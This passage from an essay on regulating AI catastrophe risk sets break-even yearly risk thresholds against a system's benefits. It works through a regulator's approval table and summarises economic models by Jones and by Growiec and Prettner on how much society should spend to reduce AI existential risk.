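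The definition of catastrophe makes an even bigger difference. The same panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which averages about 1 in 26 a year. That is nearly fifty times its overall figure for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Raising the reserve from zero to 80% tightens the limit on known hazards only fivefold, so it makes sense for a regulator to define the harm before debating the percentage.

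Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that exchanging such estimates is a good way to start a conversation about AI policy. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want mainframes or laptops. An accurate total for AI risk could be similarly unhelpful if nobody knew how much of it came from the listed hazards.

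### What each mistake costs

A regulator who wrongly refuses a system deprives people of its benefits, and one who wrongly approves it exposes them to too much risk. If a year's use of the system is worth B to each person and a catastrophe would cost each of them H, the benefit equals the expected harm when the yearly probability of catastrophe is

p = B / H

She should approve the system if the total risk is below p and refuse it if the risk is above p. The formula leaves out the small chance that a catastrophe would also end the benefits early.

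The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives a value for H in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American agencies typically value a life at about $10 million in designing safety policies. Average consumption in the United States is about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. For a catastrophe that kills everyone, the break-even probability is therefore the system's yearly benefit, as a share of consumption, divided by 180.

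| Benefit of a year's use | Per American | Break-even yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of consumption | $56 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 1% | $560 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 1.8% | about $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | $5,600 | 1 in 1,800 |

A target of 1 in 10,000 thus makes sense for a system worth about $1,000 a year to each person. A new model that only slightly improves on one people already have might be worth far less, and would then need a stricter limit.

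The same valuation gives the dollar cost of the mistakes in the decision table. With an unknown risk of 1 in 100,000, the total risk is 6 in 100,000, which costs each person $600 a year ($10 million × 6/100,000). The last two columns subtract this cost from the system's benefit.

| True unknown risk | Yearly cost of the total risk | Net value if the system is worth $1,000 | Net value if it is worth $5,600 |
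|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $600 | +$400 | +$5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,500 | −$500 | +$4,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,500 | −$9,500 | −$4,900 |

Suppose the regulator thinks the unknown risk is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. She should refuse the $1,000 system if the chance of the higher figure is above about 4% (400 / (400 + 9,500) = 0.04), because wrongly approving it can cost more than twenty times as much as wrongly refusing it. She should refuse the $5,600 system only if that chance is above about 51%. She may find it easier to say whether a 4% suspicion of the higher risk is reasonable than to defend an exact reserve, although critics could fairly call this judgement a guess too.

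These results depend on some large assumptions. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of the population, each person's chance of dying would be a tenth as high, and the break-even risk for the $1,000 system would rise to about 1 in 1,000. Valuing future generations lowers the break-even risk. In one version of his model, Jones counts a future population only as large as today's, which triples the value at stake and would put the break-even risk at 1 in 30,000. The dollar figures are also American, but people elsewhere would bear the risk too.

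### Paying to reduce the risk

A developer that fails an 80% reserve can try to make its system safer instead of abandoning it. To pass, it would have to cut the risk of its known hazards from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50,000. At $10 million a life, this reduction is worth $300 a year to each person, or roughly $100 billion across the American population. If the safeguards cost less than that, they are worth having even if there are no unknown hazards. The large reserve does little harm in that case, but it does much more when no affordable safeguard exists.

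Jones himself asked how much society should spend on making AI safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In his main example, AI brings a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if future generations are given no weight.

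He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and hard to reduce, and he gives a rough test for it:

effectiveness × years × value of the removable risk < 1

In the main example, the effectiveness is 0.5, the period is ten years and the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the product is 3 and spending is worthwhile. With a risk of 0.1%, the product falls to 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year also comes to about 0.1% over a decade. So if AI met the invented target, and reducing risk were as expensive as Jones assumes, his model would not justify a vast public programme to reduce the risk further, though cheap safeguards could still be worthwhile.

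Sceptics' estimates can look low and still be far above a target of 1 in 10,000 a year. A system that exactly met that target would take about a century to reach a 1% risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, uses probabilities of 1% to represent LeCun's view, which is at the very bottom of the range among AI experts. Even with those probabilities, a planner acting for society in their model would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger.

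### Delay and permanent loss

The break-even table assumes that a refusal costs people one year's use of a system. It would cost much more if AI sped up economic growth and the regulator stopped that growth for good. In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs. The gain is permanent, and so is the loss if everyone dies. He values a year of life at about six years' consumption, so running the AI for another year is worthwhile if the added risk of extinction is below

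10% / 6 = 1.7%, or 1 in 60

A 10% gain that lasted one year would justify a risk of only 1 in 1,800. If a refusal only delays the growth, the loss lies between the two, because people eventually catch up but are poorer in the meantime.

Jones also calculated the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking to raise growth permanently from 2% to 10% a year. This limit depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If the value falls slowly, the limit is 35%. Under two assumptions where it falls faster, the limit is 4.9% or 1.9%. If AI also halved death rates, these two lower limits would rise to 29% and 26.5%, because longer lives would offset the risk of losing them.

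These limits are the best economic argument against a large reserve. Even 1.9% is 190 times the invented target, so a regulator who permanently blocked such an AI over a risk of 1 in 5,000 would give up far more than the risk justified. But the limits apply to a choice between adopting the AI and never having it, and Jones notes that it may be best to wait if the risk can still be reduced. A developer that fails this year can return with better safeguards or a stronger safety case, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. Wrongly refusing an AI for a time is therefore usually a less serious mistake than wrongly approving it. This would no longer hold if the reserve were so large that no developer could ever pass, because the repeated refusals would amount to a ban, even though each one looked like a short delay.
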